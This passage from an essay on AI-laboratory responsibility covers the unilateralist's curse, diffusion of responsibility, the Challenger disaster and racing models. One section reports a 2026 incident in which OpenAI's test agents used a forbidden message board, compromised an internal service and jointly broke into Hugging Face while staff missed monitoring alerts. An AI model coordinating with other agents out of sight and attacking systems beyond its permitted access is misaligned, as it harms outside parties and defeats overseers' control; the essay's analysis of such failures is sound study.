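Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Critics compare this with the risk accepted by bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. This is a strong argument against anyone building such a technology. It is weaker against a single company, because AI would exist without Anthropic, while a bridge may never be built if an engineer refuses to build it. Judging Anthropic's founding requires comparing the present risk with what the risk would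 have been without the company.

For example, suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without a new laboratory. The newcomer is more careful than its rivals, so a system it built would carry a 10% risk, and it has a one in four chance of reaching the dangerous stage first. Its entry lowers the overall risk to 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%. But if its entry also makes every laboratory hurry, and this raises each one's risk by a fifth, the overall risk becomes 17.5% × 1.2 = 21%. The benefit disappears once hurrying raises the risk by more than about 14%. So a founder and a critic can agree that a company is more careful than its rivals and still disagree about whether it should exist.

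Several kinds of evidence could narrow this disagreement:

- **Staff and money.** If a new laboratory mostly takes researchers and investment from existing ones, it adds less to the race than if it brings in people and money from outside AI.
- **Rivals' internal records.** Dated messages could show whether a competitor brought forward a release, or adopted a safety practice, because of the newcomer. They would be better evidence than Amodei's own account of Anthropic's influence.
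- **Costly restraint.** A laboratory that delays a profitable product while its rivals do not has shown more than one that is careful only when it costs nothing.

None of this would show directly what would have happened without the newcomer. The field kept going during the years Musk hesitated, which is rough evidence that one person's abstention doesn't stop it. But that doesn't show his eventual entry was harmless, because his company gave the others another rival to worry about.

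An employee who hopes to make a laboratory safer from inside faces a similar calculation on a smaller scale. Her influence on safety must outweigh the progress her own work adds. In the international survey of software practitioners, speaking up did not always change the product. The argument for working there is therefore stronger for someone with authority over a release than for someone who mainly makes the models more capable.

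### The unilateralist's curse

If only the most optimistic people start AI companies, they may underestimate the risk on average, even if people in general judge it correctly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses a general version of this problem, in which any one of several parties could carry out a risky act alone. Every party wants only the common good, but each estimates the act's value with some random error. A harmful act will still happen if just one party overestimates its value enough to go ahead.

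The decision therefore depends on the most favourable estimate, not the average one. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. The winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

Australia's rabbits show how one landowner's decision can cause widespread harm, however many other landowners would have thought it a bad idea. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to the country, but there were virtually none in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly believing that a few could do little harm. They multiplied enormously and destroyed large areas of farmland.

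If each of *n* independent parties has probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act worthwhile and going ahead with it, the chance that none does so is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 10%, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 10% for one party, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. The risk rises because more parties could make the mistake, even though each is no more likely to make it.

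The value of *p* depends on how harmful the act is compared with the usual size of people's errors. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the act's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each party then has about a 16% chance of thinking the act is beneficial, and with four parties the chance that at least one does it is about 50%. Among harmful acts, the slightly harmful ones are the most likely to be carried out, because a small error is enough to make them seem beneficial.

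### Ways to lift the curse

The paper proposes a principle of conformity, under which anyone in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the bias. One way is to share and discuss information before anyone acts. This may resolve the disagreement, but it takes time, and people can know all the same facts and still disagree. Sharing also doesn't work when the information is itself dangerous, such as a recipe for a biological weapon.

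Each party can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone, by assuming that its decision is pivotal. Its decision matters only if every other party has decided against the act, so that is the case it needs to get right. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each of five parties independently judges it correctly 90% of the time. A party that favours the act would, on its own evidence, be 90% sure that it was good. But if the other four have judged it harmful, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is harmful. The lone supporter should therefore hold back, however convincing its own reasons seem.

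Few people could do this calculation for a real decision, since they would need to know how many other parties there are and how reliable each one is. Bostrom and colleagues therefore also suggest that people keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. They could obey existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they believe a majority would approve. If five independent parties each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and any one of them can act alone, the chance of a mistake is 41%. A majority vote lowers it to less than 1%, and even letting the tallest person decide lowers it to 10%.

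National laws can move the problem from developers to countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to allow it. It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among parties able to carry out an act can leave out those who could have developed the ability but thought the act was a bad idea. For example, a vote among the chief executives of frontier AI laboratories would exclude everyone who considered starting such a company and decided it was too dangerous, along with the billions of people who would live with the result.

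### Where the model fails

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, objects that people who acted alone have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who campaigned for doctors to wash their hands. The post argues that loyalty, punishment and fear of standing out already discourage people from acting alone, so a principle of conformity would be one more obstacle.

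Bostrom and colleagues largely anticipate this. They admit that it is not at all clear that their principle would have improved history, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. They answer that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped to offset this. That defence may no longer hold in science, where originality now wins prizes. A reader of the LessWrong post also objected that many of the officials who kept quiet in the Ellsberg case were involved in what the documents revealed, so they were not judging only by the common good. The same is true of laboratories that stand to profit from a release.

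The formula also assumes that the parties make their mistakes independently, which AI laboratories are unlikely to do. Their leaders read the same research and have often worked together, as Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. If all five laboratories always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful act would be 10%, the same as with one laboratory.

Partly correlated errors weaken the curse but also make voting less effective. Suppose misleading evidence fools all the laboratories 5% of the time, and they otherwise err independently at a rate that keeps each one's overall chance of error at 10%. The chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 41% to about 28%. But the chance that a majority votes for the harmful act rises from under 1% to about 5%, because a vote cannot correct an error that everyone shares.

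The model fits some decisions about AI better than others. It assumes that an act has the same value whoever carries it out, and that once one party has acted, the others have nothing left to decide. Publishing the full workings of a dangerous AI model comes close to meeting these assumptions, since nobody can undo the publication. Founding a laboratory fits less well, because founders argue that it matters who builds the technology, and because each new laboratory adds to the effect of the existing ones.

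The reverse of the curse occurs when any one party can block a good act. If an act needs the agreement of five parties and each independently makes the mistake of rejecting it 10% of the time, it fails 41% of the time. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, and members often say they do so for the common good. In AI, one laboratory that refuses to join could ruin an agreement to slow down.

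A rule that prevents harmful releases can also block beneficial ones. Suppose five laboratories each misjudge 10% of releases, and their errors are independent. If all five had to approve each release, they would let through only one in 100,000 harmful releases but block 41% of beneficial ones. A majority vote would be wrong less than 1% of the time for either kind of release, provided that the outvoted laboratories complied.

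## How organisations divide responsibility and come to accept risk

The unilateralist's curse treats each laboratory as one person. But laboratories employ hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom work on a small part of a system and don't decide whether to train or release it. After a disaster, it may be hard to find anyone who did more than a little to cause it. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials.

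Thompson wanted to judge officials one at a time. He held an official responsible for an outcome if she helped to cause it, by acting or by failing to act, unless ignorance or compulsion excuses her. He disliked both of the usual solutions. Blaming whoever is in charge may mean blaming a minister who had no way of knowing what a distant office was doing. Blaming the whole organisation treats the person who pushed for a bad policy the same as the person who typed it.

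In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that is known to have given massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. Its programmers had made errors, its designers had relied on software instead of the hardware safety locks used in earlier models, and hospital operators had got used to frequent error messages. Nissenbaum added that people escape blame by treating bugs as inevitable. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, reports the same worry about machine learning.

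Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, and his colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the problem arises only when a group is morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. A person deserves blame if she contributed to the harm, did something wrong, acted freely and could have foreseen the result. If no member meets all four conditions, no individual is to blame, however bad the outcome.

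Suppose a data team deletes unclear X-rays from a training set because they would confuse the model. A second team makes the model very accurate on the images that remain. A supplier then installs it in a hospital whose old scanner produces mostly unclear images, and patients get the wrong diagnosis. Each team followed normal practice. If none of them could have foreseen the problem, nobody is to blame. But if the supplier could have discovered it by asking one question, the supplier is at fault for not knowing, so it matters a good deal whether developers think they ought to ask.

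### Answerable for a part

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who work on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. All but one were men. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but they almost always thought somebody outside their own team should deal with it.

Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, which software engineers have practised since the 1970s. A module hides its inner workings, so other people can use it without understanding them. This lets engineers divide the work and build faster. It also encourages them to see other people's code as delivered goods and the eventual users as somebody else's concern.

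The interviewees' reasons depended on how far they were from those users. An academic who had found a general way to optimise models was pleased that it had potentially endless uses, and could think of no danger beyond the general ways people abuse machine learning. Another interviewee compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to make gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demos from existing components thought that the next engineer would know about bias, and that the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible.

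Even people close to the customer could avoid thinking about some social aspects of their work. A technical lead at a company that makes virtual-reality software for the defence industry worried about security flaws, which would make his company look bad. But he was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

None of this required bad intentions. The translation engineer apologised at the start of his interview because he thought his simple project had little to offer research on ethics. Widder and Nafus found that developers could recognise harms once they stepped outside their role as engineers. The sample is small, and frontier laboratories that build and sell their own products have shorter supply chains than those most of the interviewees worked in. But these laboratories still divide the work among many teams,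 so the same attitude could develop inside one company.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can arise from the way different suppliers' technologies interact, and may then appear only when a customer starts using the system. Suppliers may also withhold information for commercial reasons. Even without these problems, small faults add up. If a product needs ten components and each independently works 98% of the time, the product works only about 82% of the time (0.98^10), even though every supplier can truthfully describe its component as reliable.

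Widder and Nafus think that requiring every engineer to fill in a checklist of possible harms assumes a view of the whole system that nobody has. They would rather strengthen the relationships between people at different points in the chain. The translation engineer, for example, could tell the next user which kinds of text he had not tested, without having to foresee every use of his software.

### When nobody expects to be decisive

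Dividing a decision among several people can also change what each is willing to do. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people in Bonn, mainly students, €10 each if they agreed to have mice killed. The mice were healthy but unsuitable for research, and laboratories would normally have gassed them. Participants learned this only afterwards.

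Of the participants, 124 each decided alone about one mouse. The other 128 were in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. The members of each group chose at the same time, knowing that all eight mice would die if even one member took the money. Each person who took it received €10, whatever the others did.

Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 25. Every group contained at least one person who took the money, so all the mice in the group condition died.

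The researchers suggest that people in groups thought their refusal would probably achieve nothing. Suppose a participant considers the death of the mice four times as bad as €10 is good. If he decides alone, he refuses. In a group, his refusal saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse, so refusing is worth giving up €10 only if he thinks the chance of that is above 25%. Participants who thought their choice was unlikely to decide the outcome took the money much more often, which fits this explanation. Most people overestimated the chance that their choice would matter. With 41.4% refusing, the chance that seven randomly chosen others would all refuse was 0.414^7, or about 0.2%.

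The rule that one person could cause all the mice to be killed was harmful in itself. If people in groups had behaved like those who decided alone, 54% would have refused the money, and only 0.54^8, or 0.7%, of groups would have spared their mice. But people who decided alone were deciding the fate of only one mouse. Falk and colleagues estimate that 8.9% would have taken the money if they alone had decided the fate of eight mice. If people in groups had behaved like that, about 47% of groups would have spared their mice. This estimate depends on a statistical model of how much people mind killing mice, so it is uncertain how much of the harm came from the rule and how much from the excuse it gave people.

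A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. When participants decided alone, 39.7% took €10 for themselves instead. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled everyone's donation, 58.3% did. When the researchers unexpectedly repeated the choice, the share taking the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but by less than one point among people deciding alone. Participants who had seen their group's donation cancelled had learned that choosing to donate would probably make no difference.

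In another version, the eight members chose in turn and could see what the earlier ones had done. Once anyone had cancelled the donation, almost everyone who chose later kept the money, and only two of the 30 groups donated. These later members were in a similar position to a developer who joins a race others have already started. They had more reason than participants in the simultaneous version to believe that the harm would happen anyway, because they had seen it happen.

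Participants were probably sincere when they said their choice was unlikely to matter. Falk and colleagues asked uninvolved observers to estimate the same chance, and on average the observers' estimates did not differ significantly from the participants'. In the mouse experiment, 17.9% of those who were certain that refusing the money would change nothing still refused it, much as Glover's Solzhenitsyn principle recommends.

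The participants were strangers who couldn't talk to each other, and the sums were small, so the percentages may not apply to a laboratory. A laboratory can also choose a different rule, such as requiring everyone to agree. If the mice had died only when all eight members agreed, and 46% had been willing, 0.46^8, or 0.2%, of groups would have killed them. The experiment did not test this rule, though, and people might agree more readily if they expected someone else to object. A release that needs many approvals may therefore be less safe than it looks if each reviewer relies on the others to catch problems.

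### When sincere votes conflict

A group can reach a decision that most of its members oppose even if everyone takes full responsibility and votes honestly. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma. Suppose a laboratory releases a model if, and only if, its tests are adequate and its safeguards hold, and three reviewers have to decide. The first believes both conditions are met, the second believes only that the tests are adequate, and the third believes only that the safeguards hold. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one and the laboratory releases the model, although two of the three reviewers oppose the release.

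| | Are the tests adequate? | Do the safeguards hold? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | No |
| **Cleo** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each reviewer's answers are consistent, the majority's are not. Two of the three reviewers think the tests are adequate, two think the safeguards hold, and two think the laboratory should not release the model. If the chair asks for a vote on each condition and applies the rule, the laboratory releases the model even though two reviewers oppose it. If the chair asks only about release, the laboratory does not release the model, but the group cannot name a condition that a majority thinks is unmet.

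More conditions can make the conflict worse. Suppose a release must meet five conditions, and each of five reviewers doubts a different one. Every condition passes by four votes to one, yet all five reviewers oppose the release. A laboratory that collects approvals for separate parts of a model could easily reach this result if nobody asks the reviewers about the release as a whole.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no method, including majority voting, can turn every possible set of consistent individual judgements into a consistent group judgement while giving each member equal influence and deciding every question in the same way. A group that wants to be consistent must therefore give up one of the other requirements. For example, it can treat the questions differently, by voting on the conditions for release and deducing from the results whether to release the model.

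Reviewers who vote on the conditions release more safe models than reviewers who vote directly on release, but also more dangerous ones. Suppose each reviewer judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the tests are adequate and the safeguards hold, reviewers release the model 80% of the time when they vote on the conditions and 70% of the time when they vote directly on release. If the tests are adequate but the safeguards fail, they release it about 9% of the time when they vote on the conditions and 7% when they vote directly. A laboratory that considers a dangerous release much worse than an unnecessary delay should therefore vote directly on release.

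Voting on conditions also gives reviewers a reason to lie. Ben can stop the release by saying the tests are inadequate, although he thinks they are fine. He might tell himself he is protecting the public, but anyone who later reads the minutes will think the tests need more work, when most of the reviewers were satisfied with them.

If all three vote honestly and the model then does harm, Ben and Cleo can say that they opposed the release, and Ada can say that she gave her honest opinion. Pettit argues that in such cases we should hold the group itself responsible, because otherwise nobody may be fully answerable for the decision. The members are still partly responsible, since any of them could have noticed the conflict and asked for a direct vote.

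### How an organisation gets used to a warning

Ben and Cleo know what worries them, but in other organisations people gradually stop worrying about a problem they once took seriously. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber rings should have sealed.

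Vaughan began by suspecting that NASA managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to their schedule. After studying the records and interviewing participants, she decided that they had mostly followed the rules. She found a sequence that recurred in the years before the accident:

1. Engineers saw a sign of danger. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings, which the design did not allow for.
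2. They officially recognised that the risk might be greater than they had thought.
3. They studied the damage and judged that the ring would still seal the joint with even more erosion, and that the second ring would act as a backup.
4. They officially classified the risk as acceptable.
5. The shuttle flew again and came back safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement.

Each time, engineers compared the latest damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design, so no single step looked reckless to the people who took it. At first they expected no erosion, and later they accepted some if it stayed within a calculated margin. In 1985 a booster came back with one ring burned through and the backup ring damaged, but flights continued.

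The 24 earlier flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if the chance of disaster had been one in 25 on each flight, there would have been a 38% chance of completing all 24 without one (0.96^24 ≈ 0.38).

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA to wait because the forecast was much colder than at any previous launch. Cold makes rubber less flexible, and the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), had a serious gas leak past a rubber ring. NASA managers replied that a warm flight had also had a leak. The engineers had looked mainly at the flights with damage, which hid the link with temperature. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones.

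Thiokol's managers then spoke privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers withdrew the company's objection. Some engineers later said they were normally expected to prove a launch safe, but that night they had to prove it unsafe. They did not have enough data to do so, and the launch went ahead.

Vaughan thought two features of the organisation made this possible. Schedules and tight budgets had made it seem normal, even responsible, to keep flying with known problems. The division of work among many offices also hid information, so the senior officials who gave final approval never heard about the engineers' objection. Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, thought this account gave too little weight to power. In his view, engineers had recognised the danger and managers had overruled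 them. If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers with more conscientious people would have helped little, while Perrow's criticism suggests that it mattered who had the authority to decide.

Relaxing a standard is sometimes reasonable, because engineers can learn that a limit was too strict and wasteful to keep. One way to distinguish this from a mistake is to ask whether they decided before the next trial what result would make them stop. If they only interpret each new problem after it happens, they can always find a reason to carry on. NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after years of accepting damage from falling foam, and the official investigation found the same pattern.

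### Whether good organisation is enough

Perrow's own theory was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), begun after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, so small faults in different parts can combine in ways operators do not expect or understand. They are also tightly coupled, so one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent.

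Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, because they make the system more complex and can fail in new ways. Perrow also thought that these systems need two incompatible kinds of management. Local staff need the freedom to work out what has gone wrong because the system is complex, but tight coupling leaves no time for discussion and so requires strict central control. He concluded that people should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power instead of trying to manage them better.

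Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin looked instead at organisations that seemed to do dangerous work safely, which they called high-reliability organisations. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a company that ran a nuclear power plant. On a carrier, officers give the orders in routine operations, but when things get busy or dangerous, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. This partly answers Perrow's objection, since the same crew can switch between central control and local judgement.

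These organisations also encouraged people to report their own mistakes. In one well-known case, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land, and the next day his superiors praised him at a ceremony. In an organisation that punished such mistakes, he might have kept quiet.

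Counting accidents is a hard way to decide between the two theories, because Perrow's supporters can say that a safe organisation has been lucky so far, and the Berkeley group's supporters can say that an unsafe one was badly run. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which had plenty of money and discipline. He found many more close calls than he had expected, and evidence that officials had played them down, which he thought favoured Perrow's theory.

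High-reliability organisations also have the advantage of doing more repetitive work than AI laboratories. An aircraft carrier's crew lands the same kinds of aircraft thousands of times, and the landings are much alike. A frontier laboratory trains each new model to do things that the last one could not, so its staff have less reason to trust their experience.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at hacking so that it could choose suitable safeguards before releasing them, and it had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about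 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

No human ordered the attack, so the question here is what OpenAI's staff knew and decided. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report published the same day.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
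| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders link the activity to a hacking test and to agents using a message board. On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' access. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
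| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the breach. OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data is affected. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its agents were probably responsible. It stops the tests. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI agrees that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, though it stresses that this is clearer with hindsight. It has not published how many other alerts its staff were dealing with at the time, which matters because one alert would be easier to misjudge among thousands than among ten.

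The problem of many hands fits part of this history. According to OpenAI, one team had seen the message board in May and responders had come across it in June, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about it or understand its significance. Those leaders may therefore lack the knowledge that van de Poel requires for blame. The people who had seen the messages may have lacked the authority to stop the tests, or may not have realised how serious the matter was.

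But even with the work divided, some people faced a choice on 27 June, when they considered whether to stop a test and advised against stopping it. Whether they deserve blame depends on what they knew and what the rules required, which OpenAI has not explained in detail. Van de Poel's strict definition applies only if no individual was responsible, and the published facts do not establish that.

The case also resembles the Challenger disaster in that staff saw a warning, investigated, and let the work continue. After the July outage, they repaired the service and restarted the tests within two days. Cheating by AI models was already familiar in the industry, and most examples were simple, such as finding an answer on a public website. Staff may have grown used to such behaviour and so taken the new warnings less seriously, although neither OpenAI nor METR has shown this.

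The differences between the two cases are at least as important as the similarities. At NASA, people who understood the damage formally accepted it repeatedly over several years. At OpenAI, the warnings came within about six weeks, and the company has published no record of anyone deciding that agents could safely communicate without permission. Its staff treated the July outage as a security incident and repaired the weaknesses they found. They seem to have missed what the agents' behaviour implied, which is a different failure from getting used to it. Records of earlier alerts, and of what the on-call staff wrote on 27 June, could show whether both failures occurred.

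OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that misled other agents. But impossible or nearly impossible tasks were not rare in the test. Before the incident, 198 of its 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. The incident also fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents less well than the report's description suggests, because the events were less tightly coupled than the theory requires. Two weeks passed between the alert on 27 June and the attack, so people had time to intervene.

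The research on high-reliability organisations therefore fits this case better. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring the reasoning that its models write out as they work. It covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favourable, because it comes from checking the system against an incident its designers already knew about. Even so, extending the existing monitoring to these tests might have helped.

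By OpenAI's account, staff continued a safety test without understanding what was happening. More altruistic staff might have made the same mistake. The discursive dilemma and the pivotality experiment explain little here, since the account doesn't mention a vote on whether to continue the tests, or staff who went along with something they considered wrong because others would do it anyway.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules on when staff must pass a concern upwards, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a test. If responders to the most serious alerts can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company now expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it fell on those who wanted to stop.

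This rule will be hard to keep if most alarms are false. Suppose one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor flags 90% of dangerous runs and 1% of harmless ones. It would raise more than 100 false alarms for every real one. After months of pausing important work for nothing, responders might start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly, which would be a normalisation of deviance in the system meant to prevent accidents. The company could reduce this danger by making the monitor more accurate, or by recording every alarm that staff dismiss and having other people review a sample.

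Outsiders have only a partial view of what happened inside OpenAI. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days there, but their task was to study the agents, not OpenAI's own investigation or its planned changes. They also did not cover the warning in May, because the agreed period began on 26 June. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It stood by its own conclusions, but it did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check the report's claims.

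The history of warnings therefore depends on OpenAI's own account. Companies seldom invent embarrassing facts about themselves, so the admissions are probably true, but OpenAI may have left others out. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong copy of METR's report, wanted a neutral investigator to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as American transport accident investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Vaughan could correct the first explanation of the Challenger disaster because a public inquiry had collected NASA's documents and questioned its staff under oath.

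## How competition changes what well-meaning developers do

A laboratory can improve its monitoring and write clearer rules for stopping a test, but its rivals are still trying to overtake it. Competition can make a risky choice sensible for people whose values have not changed. It can also weaken people's consciences, so that they become willing to do things they would otherwise refuse. Or it can drive careful companies out of business without changing anyone's conduct. An agreement between companies could change which choices are sensible, but it would do little for people whose consciences had already weakened.

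### Two laboratories that only want to avoid disaster

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, care only about avoiding a catastrophe. Each thinks the risk will be 10% if it leads the field and 30% if its rival does. A laboratory that races is certain to overtake one that holds back, but each laboratory that races adds five percentage points to the risk, because people in a hurry make more mistakes. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of leading. The table shows A's estimate of the risk in each case.

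| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 20% | 35% |
| **A races** | 15% | 30% |

A thinks that racing lowers the risk by five percentage points, whatever B does. B thinks the same about its own racing, so both race. Each then puts the risk at 30%, although it thinks the risk would have been 20% if neither had raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma even though neither laboratory is selfish. Both want exactly the same thing, and distrust alone is enough to make them race.

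The laboratories could avoid racing without trusting each other completely. Racing seems worthwhile only while the gap between the two risk estimates is more than twice the risk that one racing laboratory adds, or ten points here. If each thought the risk under its rival was 18% instead of 30%, the gap would be eight points and both would hold back.

The two laboratories cannot both be right about which is safer. If A is right, the world would be better off if A raced and B let A take the lead, since the risk would be 15%. But B believes the opposite just as sincerely. Appeals to conscience will not help, because both already have the right goal, but an independent comparison of their safety practices might. If it convinced them that the risk was 20% whoever led, both would see racing as harmful whatever the other did, and neither would race.

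### How rivalry and information affect safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between any number of teams to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has three main ingredients:

- **Capability** is a team's skill, a random number between 0 and *µ*. The larger *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- **Safety level**, *s*, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
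- **Enmity**, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it doesn't care who succeeds. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the next by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below *s* − 0.3. With enmity at 1, the runner-up gets nothing from losing, so it will overtake whenever it can do so with any safety at all. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.6, because the runner-up would get 0.3 by overtaking and the same 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) by letting the leader win. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by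 the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The calculation is different if no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by *ε* in the one race in *n* that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). With two teams, enmity *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, this gives *s* = 1, so both teams take every precaution.

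The risk of disaster with *µ* at 2, worked out from the paper's formulas, is as follows.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity and extra teams make the race more dangerous, as one would expect. More surprisingly, information about rivals can too. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut its safety, while a team that knows nothing about the race has little reason to, since a small cut would seldom decide the result. With two teams, *µ* at 2 and enmity at 1, the leader cuts its safety whenever it is ahead by less than 1, which happens in three quarters of races.

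In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know no team's capability, including their own, than when they know more. Teams that know every team's capability are sometimes more dangerous than teams that know only their own, but they can be safer when skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams and both *µ* and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 67% if they know both capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own.

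The harmful information is about capability, so this does not count against all openness between laboratories. Learning that a rival takes proper precautions could reduce the distrust in the earlier example. Inspectors might therefore do the most good by reporting on each company's safety measures without revealing how close the race is. Companies now tend to do the reverse, publishing test scores that show rivals who is ahead. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

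The model assumes that everyone agrees on how safe each team is. Under that assumption, good intentions seem to solve the problem, because every team takes full precautions if enmity is 0. In the example with A and B, neither laboratory bears the other ill will, but each values the other's victory less than its own because it thinks the other's is more likely to end badly. Distrust then has much the same effect as enmity. The model also assumes a single prize and a single winner, whereas several AI companies can make money at once.

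### Less time for safety research

Racing can be dangerous even if nobody deliberately skips a precaution. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety research, so they know less when the next one arrives. The paper borrows a simple picture in which development is safe as long as a developer's most capable system stays within the range of capability the developer can handle safely. Racing increases that system's capability and slows the growth of the safe range.

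Going slower also carries risk, because people keep using risky systems for longer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the danger of having a system in use, which builds up each month, from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. The paper's model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and runs for 18 months at full speed. At that speed, a laboratory uses half its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety.

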